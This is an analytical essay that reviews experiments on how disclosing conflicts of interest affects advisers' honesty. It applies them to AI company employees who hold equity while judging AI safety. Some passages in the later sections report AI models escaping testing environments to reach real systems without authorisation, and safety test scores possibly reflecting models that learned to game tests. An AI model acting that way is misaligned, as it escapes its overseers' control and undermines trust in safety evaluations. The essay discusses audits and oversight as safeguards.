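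In each round, advisers examined a jar up close and wrote a suggested value on a form. They knew that the jar held between $10 and $30. The experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator. Estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and guessed its value. They earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they were more than $5 off.

Some advisers earned money when their estimator guessed accurately. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. One group's form disclosed this to the estimator in a line of large bold type under the suggestion, and another group's form did not. All advisers also wrote down their own best estimate, which the estimator never saw, and earned up to $2 for its accuracy.

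The table shows the averages for each group. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's private estimate | Advice | Estimator's guess | Estimator's earnings per round | Adviser's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 | $1.69 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 | $1.50 |
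| High guesses, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict departed from the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who didn't, and that difference could be due to chance. With disclosure, estimators earned 34 cents less per round and advisers earned 36 cents more. Both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052 and p = 0.07).

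After disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, because people tended to underestimate the coins' value and the exaggerated advice raised their average guess. But individual guesses were further off, by $6.69 on average compared with $5.14 without disclosure. Some estimators probably accepted the inflated advice while others discounted it too heavily.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, avoided this complication by using houses in Pittsburgh, whose prices people could judge better. The experiment, described in Cain's dissertation, had 261 participants, and each adviser kept the same estimator for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they were paid for accuracy, $236,000 when they were paid for high guesses and didn't disclose it, and $255,000 when they were paid for high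 guesses and disclosed it. Estimators took about $14,000 more off the advice when they knew of the conflict, which didn't make up for the extra $19,000 of exaggeration. They earned $0.87 per house with disclosure, compared with $1.37 without it.

Sah repeated Cain and colleagues' house study in 2019. Advisers again exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed, but there was little or no evidence that disclosure changed how recipients used the advice. When the two experiments were combined, however, recipients earned less with disclosure.

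### Advisers knew they were exaggerating

Advisers' private estimates in the coin-jar experiment show how much of the exaggeration was sincere. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.10 more. The private estimates of advisers with a conflict were slightly higher than those of advisers without one, but not significantly (p = 0.18). Cain suggests that some advisers may have partly come to believe their own exaggerations, perhaps to feel less guilty.

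In the house study, advisers' private estimates averaged between $200,000 and $204,000 in every group, whether or not they had a conflict. Judging by the published standard deviations, the conflict might have raised these estimates by about $6,000 at most. Advisers with a conflict gave advice that exceeded their private estimates by about $31,000 when the conflict was not disclosed and $52,000 when it was.

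These experiments are therefore weak evidence that financial stakes bias sincere judgment. They mainly measure what people are willing to say for money, and disclosure changed that without visibly changing what advisers believed. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, agents who valued a company for its buyer or seller differed by millions of dollars even in their private estimates, but they had a client to represent, while the advisers here had only a bonus.

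### Moral licensing and strategic exaggeration

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why disclosure makes advice worse. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice further because they expect recipients to discount it.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, concede that strategic exaggeration may not make much logical sense, because an adviser with no scruples would already be exaggerating as much as possible. But it does make sense in the coin-jar game, where the bonus stopped rising once a guess was $5 too high. An adviser who expected the estimator to take the advice at face value needed to add only about $5, while one who expected the estimator to subtract $3 needed to add $8.

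The 2011 paper includes studies meant to separate the two causes. In one, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as expected if they were exaggerating strategically, but a smaller group toned it down so that recipients wouldn't dismiss it. In another, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. That supports moral licensing, although the study measured opinions about biased advice rather than the advice people give. Neither result shows how much each cause contributed to the extra $4 in the coin-jar experiment.

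Moral licensing, the idea that people who have behaved well feel freer to behave badly afterwards, also has a troubled record as a general theory. It began with a 2001 experiment by Monin and Miller, in which people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Two reviews of the research put the average effect at about 0.3 standard deviations.

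That figure is probably too high, because journals prefer to publish positive results. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways and got estimates of −0.05 and 0.18. Of the three large replication efforts they describe, two, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found no effect, and one, with 3,134 participants, found an effect of 0.15.

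Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of published experiments with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing. In the replications, 8% did, 20% showed the opposite (good behaviour leading to more good behaviour), and 72% showed neither. One of the researchers, Don Moore, had helped propose moral licensing as an explanation for the coin-jar results.

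All of these replications took place online, which may matter. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they found an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when other people could observe the participants and essentially none when nobody could. If they are right, people use good behaviour to protect their reputation with others more than their self-image. The coin-jar advisers are hard to place in either group, because they were anonymous but a stranger read their advice.

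The failed replications of moral licensing experiments weaken the explanation of the coin-jar results less than they might seem to. The advisers hadn't chosen to disclose anything, so they had little reason to feel that they had earned moral credit. They could still have felt that exaggeration was fair once the other player knew the rules, as bluffing is in poker. That excuse doesn't depend on people weighing good deeds against bad ones, and few of the experiments on moral licensing are relevant to it.

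### Why a warning doesn't protect the recipient

People have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it, even when they know it is misleading. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States and offered prizes for accuracy. Each quantity came with a suggested answer 50% above or below the correct figure. Some students also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

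Even someone who can discount an adviser's estimate has to decide how much to discount it. A patient who learns that a surgeon owns shares in a device company can't easily tell whether this has changed the surgeon's recommendation, let alone by how much.

In another of the 2011 experiments, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues report that the second opinion seemed to help only when the conflicted advice was clearly biased, both advisers' positions were disclosed, and the two pieces of advice arrived together.

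Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments on this effect in *The Burden of Disclosure*. In one, people chose between two dice, each with its own set of prizes. Die A's prizes were worth more than twice as much as die B's on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred die A. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the person they advised chose B. When these advisers recommended B, 81% of recipients who knew about the conflict followed the advice, compared with 52% of those who didn't know.

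Recipients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but they felt more pressure to follow the advice. Sah and colleagues give two reasons for this pressure. People may feel obliged to help an adviser who has disclosed what they stand to gain. They may also worry that refusing will look like an accusation of dishonesty, a worry the researchers call insinuation anxiety. In a related study, people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. Those who heard the doctor mention a financial interest trusted the doctor less but said they would be more uncomfortable turning the recommendation down. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found similar discomfort in three medical scenarios and in a field experiment with real money.

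The prizes in the dice experiment were small, such as a $5 gift card, so recipients gave up little by helping the adviser. People might resist more if their savings or health were at stake. Recipients were far less likely to follow the bad advice when they learned about the conflict secretly from someone other than the adviser. They were also less likely to follow it when they could choose in private or had time to think.

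Some recipients take disclosure as a good sign. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) studied short, clear disclosures on blogs in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*. Sah explains in a review, *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), that such disclosures can make a writer more persuasive by suggesting expertise, since companies presumably pay people who know the subject.

Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, point out that many earlier experiments paired conflicts of interest with poor advice, whereas many practitioners say that conflicted advisers usually give good advice. Recipients who become suspicious and discount good advice may be worse off.

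### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

The coin-jar advisers couldn't give up their bonus, but many professionals can. Sah and Loewenstein tested whether having that choice changes the effect of disclosure in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. Recipients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they estimated the number of filled dots to within 10. Advisers earned $5 if the recipient's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

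When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again increased their exaggeration, which averaged 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it.

In the next experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 for an accurate estimate instead. When they would have to disclose the conflict, 33% kept it, compared with 63% when they wouldn't. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots without disclosure to 8 with it, and recipients' earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73. Advisers who kept the conflict exaggerated no more with disclosure than without it. A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had similar results. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, and every adviser who had refused the conflict chose to say so.

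Disclosure worked here by changing which advisers had a conflict when they gave advice. Most of the advisers who refused the conflict in the second experiment gave an ethical reason, and on average they earned less than those who kept it. Some probably also expected recipients to ignore conflicted advice. A physician can likewise refuse a company's lunch, but an auditor whose client pays the fee can't simply refuse the conflict.

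### Sanctions, reputation and professional duty

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, gave recipients two ways to respond to an adviser they distrusted. The recipients played investors, who estimated a number between 1 and 100 and decided how much to bet on their estimate. Advisers knew the number was between 26 and 50, so an honest suggestion was 38. Advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, but only if the investor placed a bet. In some sessions, investors could also commit to paying 10 points to fine an adviser 25 points if they lost the bet and the advice had been badly wrong.

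| | Advisers' average distance from 38 | Investors' average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no fines | 20 | $9.30 |
| No disclosure, fines possible | 20 | $10.20 |
| Disclosure, no fines | 15 | $11.20 |
| Disclosure, fines possible | 10 | $13.40 |

Disclosure without fines did not significantly change the advice, but the results make a backfire as large as the one with coin jars unlikely. One reason may be that investors could decline to bet, so advisers had something to lose by seeming biased. When fines weren't possible, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict placed no bet, while all of those who didn't know placed one.

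Combining disclosure with fines clearly reduced bias, even though only 15% of investors in that condition committed to using the fine. At that rate, an adviser who exaggerated lost less than 4 points on average to fines, while raising the investor's estimate by 30 earned 12. Advisers must have expected more punishment than they would have received, or disliked the prospect of a fine for reasons other than money.

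Concern for their reputation might similarly restrain advisers. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had experts estimate the values of two jars of coins from photographs. Clients chose an expert using star ratings from other clients. An expert earned 75 cents for each client who chose them, and 50 cents more if the client then picked jar A. Experts didn't favour jar A without disclosure, but with disclosure they valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. The shift was small, about 3% of a typical jar's value, and only 18 experts took part in each version.

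Deck and Tracy conclude that reputation can control a conflict of interest by itself and that disclosure interferes with this. But the experts in their experiment earned most of their income by being chosen, so they gave up little by being honest. Schmidt and Koch also found that disclosure made misreporting more likely at first, but it reduced bias once participants had gained experience.

The results for working professionals seem to conflict. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among financial and medical professionals. Among people who were only playing these roles, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Sah argues that disclosure reminds advisers of what others expect of them, and that people expect doctors to put patients first but financial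 advisers to look after themselves.

*Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* (Jamal, Marshall and Tan, 2016) reports an experiment with experienced professional valuers. When the conflict gave valuers a reason to favour their current client, disclosure made their valuations more favourable to that client. When the conflict gave them a reason to act against the client, they still favoured the client, and disclosure had no effect.

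These findings may be compatible. If disclosure reminds professionals to put clients first, it should help a patient, who is the client. But it could harm an investor who relies on a valuation that someone else commissioned, because the valuer's loyalty is to that person. It could also harm investors who rely on a company's auditor.

### Does disclosure help only when lies are obvious?

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments favourable to disclosure are unrealistic, because disclosure works best in laboratories where it is obvious that an adviser is lying. Schmidt and Koch's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback later exposed advice outside it. Church and Kuang automatically fined advisers whose advice was too far off. In some of Sah's experiments, medical advisers knew that the option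 they would profit from was clearly worse. A real doctor who recommends the wrong drug can nearly always say, and often believe, that it seemed right at the time.

Cain helped design the coin-jar experiments and so is defending earlier work, but the argument implies a prediction that can be checked against the other experiments.

| Experiment | What advisers knew | Could recipients or the rules expose a lie? | Effect of disclosure on bias |
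|---|---|---|---|
| Cain and colleagues, coin jars | A range of $10 to $30 | Not clearly | Increased |
| Cain and colleagues, houses | Prices of similar houses | Not clearly | Increased |
| Deck and Tracy | Photographs of the jars | Not clearly | Increased |
| Schmidt and Koch | A narrow range | Yes, through feedback | Increased, then decreased |
| Church and Kuang, no fines | A narrow range | No | No clear change |
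| Church and Kuang, fines possible | A narrow range | Yes | Decreased |
| Sah and Loewenstein, conflict unavoidable | The exact answer | No | Increased |
| Sah and Loewenstein, conflict avoidable | The exact answer | No | Decreased |

Most of the table supports Cain and Banker, with one refinement. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the exact answer, so they couldn't have told themselves that a false one was an honest mistake. Disclosure still backfired when they couldn't avoid the conflict. Its effect seems to depend on whether someone else can expose the lie, rather than on whether the adviser knows it is one.

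The last row is an exception. When advisers could refuse the conflict, disclosure helped even though recipients had no better way to catch a lie. The benefit came before anyone gave advice, so Cain and Banker's objection doesn't explain it.

Their objection also applies to the coin-jar experiments. Cain and Banker want to know whether disclosure works on people who are biased without realising it, but the private estimates show that most of the coin-jar advisers' exaggeration was deliberate, though harder to prove. Advisers who sincerely believe their biased advice have no lie to excuse, so disclosure might not make the advice worse, and the threat of exposure might not improve it. None of these experiments tests such advisers separately.

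### Disclosure to patients and the public

Field studies have mostly looked at trust and payments rather than the quality of advice. Rose and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, summarised by Deck and Tracy, in which patients received information about their physicians' financial ties to industry. The patients became more aware of those ties, but they trusted their physicians as much as before and were no less likely to attend their appointments.

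The laboratory experiments suggest that disclosure should reduce trust, but real patients may already know and like their doctor, or may consider the payments harmless. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' or institutions' financial ties to drug companies. They also cite an earlier trial by Pearson, Kleinman and Rusinak (2006) to support the view that disclosure can increase trust if patients take it as a sign of honesty or professional standing. Disclosure could still do harm when trust is unchanged, because it may affect the advice itself. The coin-jar results concern what advisers do, but the patient experiment, as summarised, doesn't address whether physicians changed their advice.

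Disclosure laws might work by changing physicians' behaviour even if patients ignore the information. Deck and Tracy describe research finding that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions for both branded and generic versions fell, so the law didn't simply move patients to cheaper equivalents. The drop in statin prescriptions may have harmed some patients if physicians were already prescribing too few.

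The federal Sunshine Act had little effect on the average payment, but companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors. A study of states with public disclosure laws found that payments fell for physicians who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. As in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, some physicians may have given up a conflict of interest rather than disclose it. If so, they were mostly the ones with the least money at stake.

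## How far the findings apply to AI company employees

No published study appears to have tested whether equity changes what AI company employees believe about their employer's safety record. A clean test would randomly assign staff to be paid in shares or in cash, and no company seems to have tried that. No one seems to have compared employees' risk estimates with the size of their shareholdings either. The nearest evidence comes from Google's prediction markets, which covered topics such as project deadlines rather than safety.

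Surveys of AI experts don't show whether equity biases employees' judgment, because they compare occupations rather than shareholdings. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged more than 3. Much of that difference probably reflects who goes into each occupation. If a survey found that AI company staff worried less than academics, equity would be only one of several possible reasons.

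### What employees stand to gain

Leading AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity. Job listings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI suggest that these staff include people whose job is to judge risk, according to the online proposal *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*.

AI company employees can have very large sums at stake. Investors valued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, at $965 billion in a 2026 funding round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. At that price, an employee who owned a thousandth of 1% of the company would have shares worth about $9.7 million. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* to sell shares to the public for the first time. A listing would make it much easier for employees to sell their shares.

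Vesting affects when employees can afford to speak or leave. The former employee Jacob Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. Unvested shares give a worried employee a reason to stay and keep quiet, which the employee can do without changing their mind. But the owner of vested shares gains if the company does well, even after leaving, so a former employee can have as large a financial stake in the company's reputation as a current one.

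Anthropic has tried to limit this conflict of interest through the way its board is chosen. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, people with large financial stakes in Anthropic can override this safeguard.

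Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company also matches some employees' donations of shares.

### Comparing their situation with the experiments

Financial stakes shifted beliefs most when the evidence was open to interpretation. The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is very open to interpretation, which points to more bias among AI company employees. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Good scores on safety tests may only mean that the models learned in training to game the tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,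 had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

An episode in 2026 shows how much room there can be for a comfortable interpretation. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments that summer and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best explained by a misconfiguration and weren't evidence that the model had the wrong goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter was a public statement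 by a company with a lot to lose, so it isn't evidence of what any employee believed, but it shows that a comfortable explanation was available to employees who wanted to believe it.

A financial stake should do less to distort an employee's answers to safety questions that are mostly a matter of record, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or published a report on time.

Slow feedback is another reason to expect more bias among AI company employees. Google's markets settled every quarter, and the early optimism in their prices eventually disappeared. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely may wait years to find out, and a year without one is weak evidence, because even if the risk were 5% a year, 19 years out of 20 would pass without a catastrophe.

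Smaller failures are discovered sooner. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic marked down its earlier assessment of chemical and biological misuse after discovering an 11-month gap in one of its filters. In the same report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Employees with a stake can evidently still move towards an unwelcome conclusion.

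Employees learn about their equity when they get a job offer, usually before they see any of the company's internal evidence. In the commission experiments, advisers who learned about their commission first gave more biased advice, although the order changed their beliefs about the product by only about 2 percentage points. An employee who published a view of AI risk before joining has some protection from this bias, because a written estimate is harder to abandon quietly.

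The effect of the stake's size is much less clear. In Mayraz's model, bias is proportional to the stake, but that can't hold from £12 to several million dollars, or employees would be unable to see any danger at all. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, larger losses didn't increase the bias. If Saccardo and Serra-Garcia are right that people who are paid enough need no excuse to act in their own interest, large shareholdings probably increase bias in what employees say and do, but not necessarily in what they believe.

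Employees also have a reason to get the answer right, since a catastrophe would harm them and their families. However, one person's private estimate has little effect on whether a catastrophe happens, so wishful thinking does that person little harm. Fear may increase wishful thinking, as Engelmann and colleagues' experiment with electric shocks suggests. An AI catastrophe would harm outsiders too, so the prospect of that harm can't explain a difference between them and employees.

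Loyalty probably matters at least as much as equity. Law students favoured their own side half an hour after learning which it was, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' study favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee. AI company employees may spend years on a shared project with people they like and admire. This suggests more bias than in the experiments, and paying everyone in cash instead of equity wouldn't remove it.

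But some employees took their jobs because they were worried about AI, and they may identify with the cause of safety more than with their employer. Huamani reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon after he resigned with a public warning.

Professional norms could make this bias stronger or weaker among AI company employees. A financial auditor can lose a licence or face a lawsuit for approving false accounts, while no comparable body licenses people to assess AI risk. But some AI safety teams seem to expect their members to discuss danger openly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote a document for colleagues explaining why he was very worried about future models, then published a version as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). In King's auditing experiment, pressure from a group with its own norms removed a bias.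 A norm of candour might do the same in an AI company, provided managers don't ignore what candid employees tell them.

### Whether pledged shares still bias their owner

AI company staff have publicly debated how much their own shares affect them. In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced he was leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He wrote that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but acknowledged that the shares might still distort his incentives.

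A critic asked why he would accept equity at all. The critic thought that someone whose work might show that further training is unsafe should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose a fortune from that finding.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said equity might bias his beliefs about risk, and that even if it didn't, he could benefit personally from a decision that was bad for the world. He accepted the shares for the time being because of what he could donate and because he cared about financial security and helping his family. He said he would keep the decision under review.

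An Anthropic employee who had legally pledged half of their shares to charity thought their equity influenced them very little. They had argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and had never noticed the value of their shares affecting them. They thought their social surroundings mattered far more, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had easily ten times the effect.

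Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The experiments support that reply, since Moore and colleagues' agents greatly underestimated how much their role had swayed them. The experiments also support part of the employee's argument, because loyalty can bias people without any money at stake. But another participant in the debate pointed out that the influence of loyalty is no reason to ignore the influence of money.

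Pledging shares removes some of the personal gain but leaves a reason to want the company to succeed. The employee accepted this but argued that their own pledge added little to that reason. Their colleagues planned to give far larger sums to similar causes, so the employee would have wanted Anthropic to do well commercially even without owning any shares.

Matching donations can make the total larger. According to the same employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar that early employees donate, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for each dollar that later employees donate, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee owns $10 million of shares and pledges half. The employee keeps $5 million, and charities can expect $20 million. If the share price then halves, and the match falls with it, the employee loses $2.5 million instead of the $5 million they would have lost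 without the pledge, but the charities lose $10 million.

Whether the pledge reduces this person's bias depends on which loss they care about more. Thaler found no bias towards good news about strangers, so a wish to help others may distort beliefs less than personal gain does. But a donor who sees giving as central to their life also has a self-image to protect, and Thaler did find bias on questions that bear on self-image.

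*Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* offers a simpler remedy for people who judge risk. The objection that AI companies don't have enough cash hardly applies to Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. Carlsmith raised a harder problem. If safety staff give up equity and get nothing in return, their jobs will pay far less than jobs making the models more capable, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose those jobs instead. Paying safety staff the same total amount in cash would avoid this.

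### Reviews, resignations and donations

METR's reviews allow a rough comparison between insiders and outsiders. In one from October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's training and safeguards.

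If Anthropic's staff overestimated their own safeguards, they resembled the Google employees who were most overoptimistic about finishing their own projects. But comparing Anthropic's judgment with METR's isn't a clean test of bias. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so employees who knew the safeguards first-hand may have had good reasons to trust them. People who join METR have also chosen to look for danger in AI models, which may make them stricter. And there has been no catastrophe or long safe period to show which side judged the safeguards correctly.

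The disagreement will matter more as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk was low partly because the models had limited abilities. As models become more capable, that reason weakens, and a judgment that the risk is low depends more on the safeguards.

Some AI company employees give alarming estimates of AI risk. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that working for an AI company makes people deny danger. However, he judged current models to be low-risk, and he had written in 2025 that most of them were pretty well aligned. A person can fear AI in general and still judge their employer's record too favorably. Nobody can observe what Hubinger would have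 estimated if he worked elsewhere.

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is stronger evidence of sincerity because it cost him money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and warned that the company and its competitors were gambling with people's lives. He also criticised OpenAI, his previous employer, in which he still owned equity.

Coxon's case doesn't show that equity had biased the people who stayed. Perhaps he saw the danger clearly because he owned no vested shares in Anthropic, or perhaps he was so worried that no amount of equity would have kept him. Employees who share his doubts but wait for their shares to vest don't appear in the news. Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his view of its record so far was not far from that of the colleagues he left. He worried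 that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

If the most worried employees resign, the average view among a company's staff also becomes more favourable, even if nobody changes their mind. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) described several departures and warnings, but noted that most people at the companies remained confident that they could steer the technology safely. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* suggests that managers might also promote people with convenient views, and that employees might join teams that share their beliefs and then seldom talk to other teams. These are possibilities rather than findings, but each would produce a selection effect that looks like bias from equity.

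Political donations show what some employees will pay for. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, analysed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million to two political networks, one of which opposed Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported state laws on AI safety. But 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000, and a few gave another $405,000 to committees that backed him. At Anthropic, 45 employees gave Bores $254,000, and Amodei gave $1 million to a committee that supported him.

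The OpenAI donors clearly weren't following their president. They supported the same side as Anthropic's donors, whose chief executive was also on that side. Among people who donate, the employer's politics don't seem to determine which side they support. But donors are a small and unusual group. Zhao Li, a political scientist quoted by Mission Local, described them as people with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, secure jobs. Supporting a safety law is also different from criticising OpenAI's record, since a donor could think that OpenAI is careful and that the law would mainly restrain its competitors.

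### Whether a warning is also an advertisement

Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings seem more credible because they appear to go against their financial interests. Sceptics dispute this, since calling a technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Huamani reports that some people see such warnings as a way to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that the fears he described were a marketing stunt.

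Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as mentioning the risk of human extinction only briefly and playing down the danger quite a lot. If talk of danger helped sell shares, a company would be expected to stress it when asking investors for money, so this reading counts against the sceptics' argument. It doesn't refute the argument, because talk of danger might attract customers, recruits and journalists while putting investors off.

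The argument is also stronger for some warnings than for others. An employee who says "My employer skipped the tests it promised to run" has more to lose than one who says "AI could soon be powerful enough to end humanity", which may flatter every company that builds AI. The listener can therefore rely more on the warning about skipped tests.

### How much an insider's word is worth

A listener can use an insider's statement without knowing whether the insider is sincere. The statement's strength as evidence depends on how much more often the insider would make it if it were true than if it were false. The figures in this table are invented, and they assume that the listener starts out thinking a company's model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

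| Statement | How often they say it if the model is safe | How often they say it if it isn't | Listener's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider: "It is safe" | 95% | 60% | 61% that it is safe |
| Outsider: "It is safe" | 85% | 25% | 77% that it is safe |
| Insider: "It is not safe" | 5% | 40% | 89% that it is not safe |
| Outsider: "It is not safe" | 15% | 75% | 83% that it is not safe |

With even starting odds, the calculation for the first row is

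0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

The insider in this example is better than the outsider at recognising a safe model, but their reassurance is weaker evidence because they would often call an unsafe model safe too. Their warning is stronger evidence than the outsider's, because someone who nearly always calls the model safe must have seen something unusual to say otherwise.

The listener's answer would be 61% whether the 60% came from biased belief, lying or the company's choice of whom to hire, so the cause matters only when choosing a remedy.

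Agreement among insiders can be misleading when they influence each other's views. If ten insiders all said the model was safe, the listener's belief that it was safe would rise from 50% to 99% if they had judged independently, but only to 61% if nine of them had adopted the view of the tenth. Google's employees picked up opinions from the people who sat near them, so agreement among ten colleagues in one office is likely to be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent witnesses.

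Suppose the sceptics are right that warnings attract attention and customers, and that insiders therefore sound the alarm about a safe model 20% of the time instead of 5%. An insider's alarm would then raise the listener's belief that the model isn't safe only to 67%.

Real listeners don't know any of these percentages, and an employee who discloses their shares doesn't supply them.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

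Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

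A company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest that exists in financial auditing. Paying a flat fee would help only partly, because the auditor would still know who the client is and might want to be hired again next year.

The Gujarat pollution audits suggest a stronger remedy. Reports there became far more accurate under a package of changes that included assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and having their work independently rechecked. Stan lists none of these among the commitments. The six companies could adopt some voluntarily, for example by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditors.

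The rechecks would be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can remeasure a factory's emissions, but nobody can measure the probability that a model will turn against its developers. Cotra warns that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Auditors could still usefully check matters of record, such as whether a company's monitoring covered all of its training runs. A second auditor could repeat those checks and expose careless or dishonest work by the first.

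Two auditors may disagree on an open question without either being wrong. It might still help if each reached a conclusion before reading the company's. Jurkovic and colleagues started from Anthropic's written case, as a financial auditor starts from the client's accounts. Moore and colleagues expected auditors who start this way to be more lenient, but their experiment with working auditors didn't detect this effect.

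Anthropic went further than hiring an auditor in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has (Akinai 2026, in Japanese). Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do their review under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication altogether, but Anthropic removed nothing.

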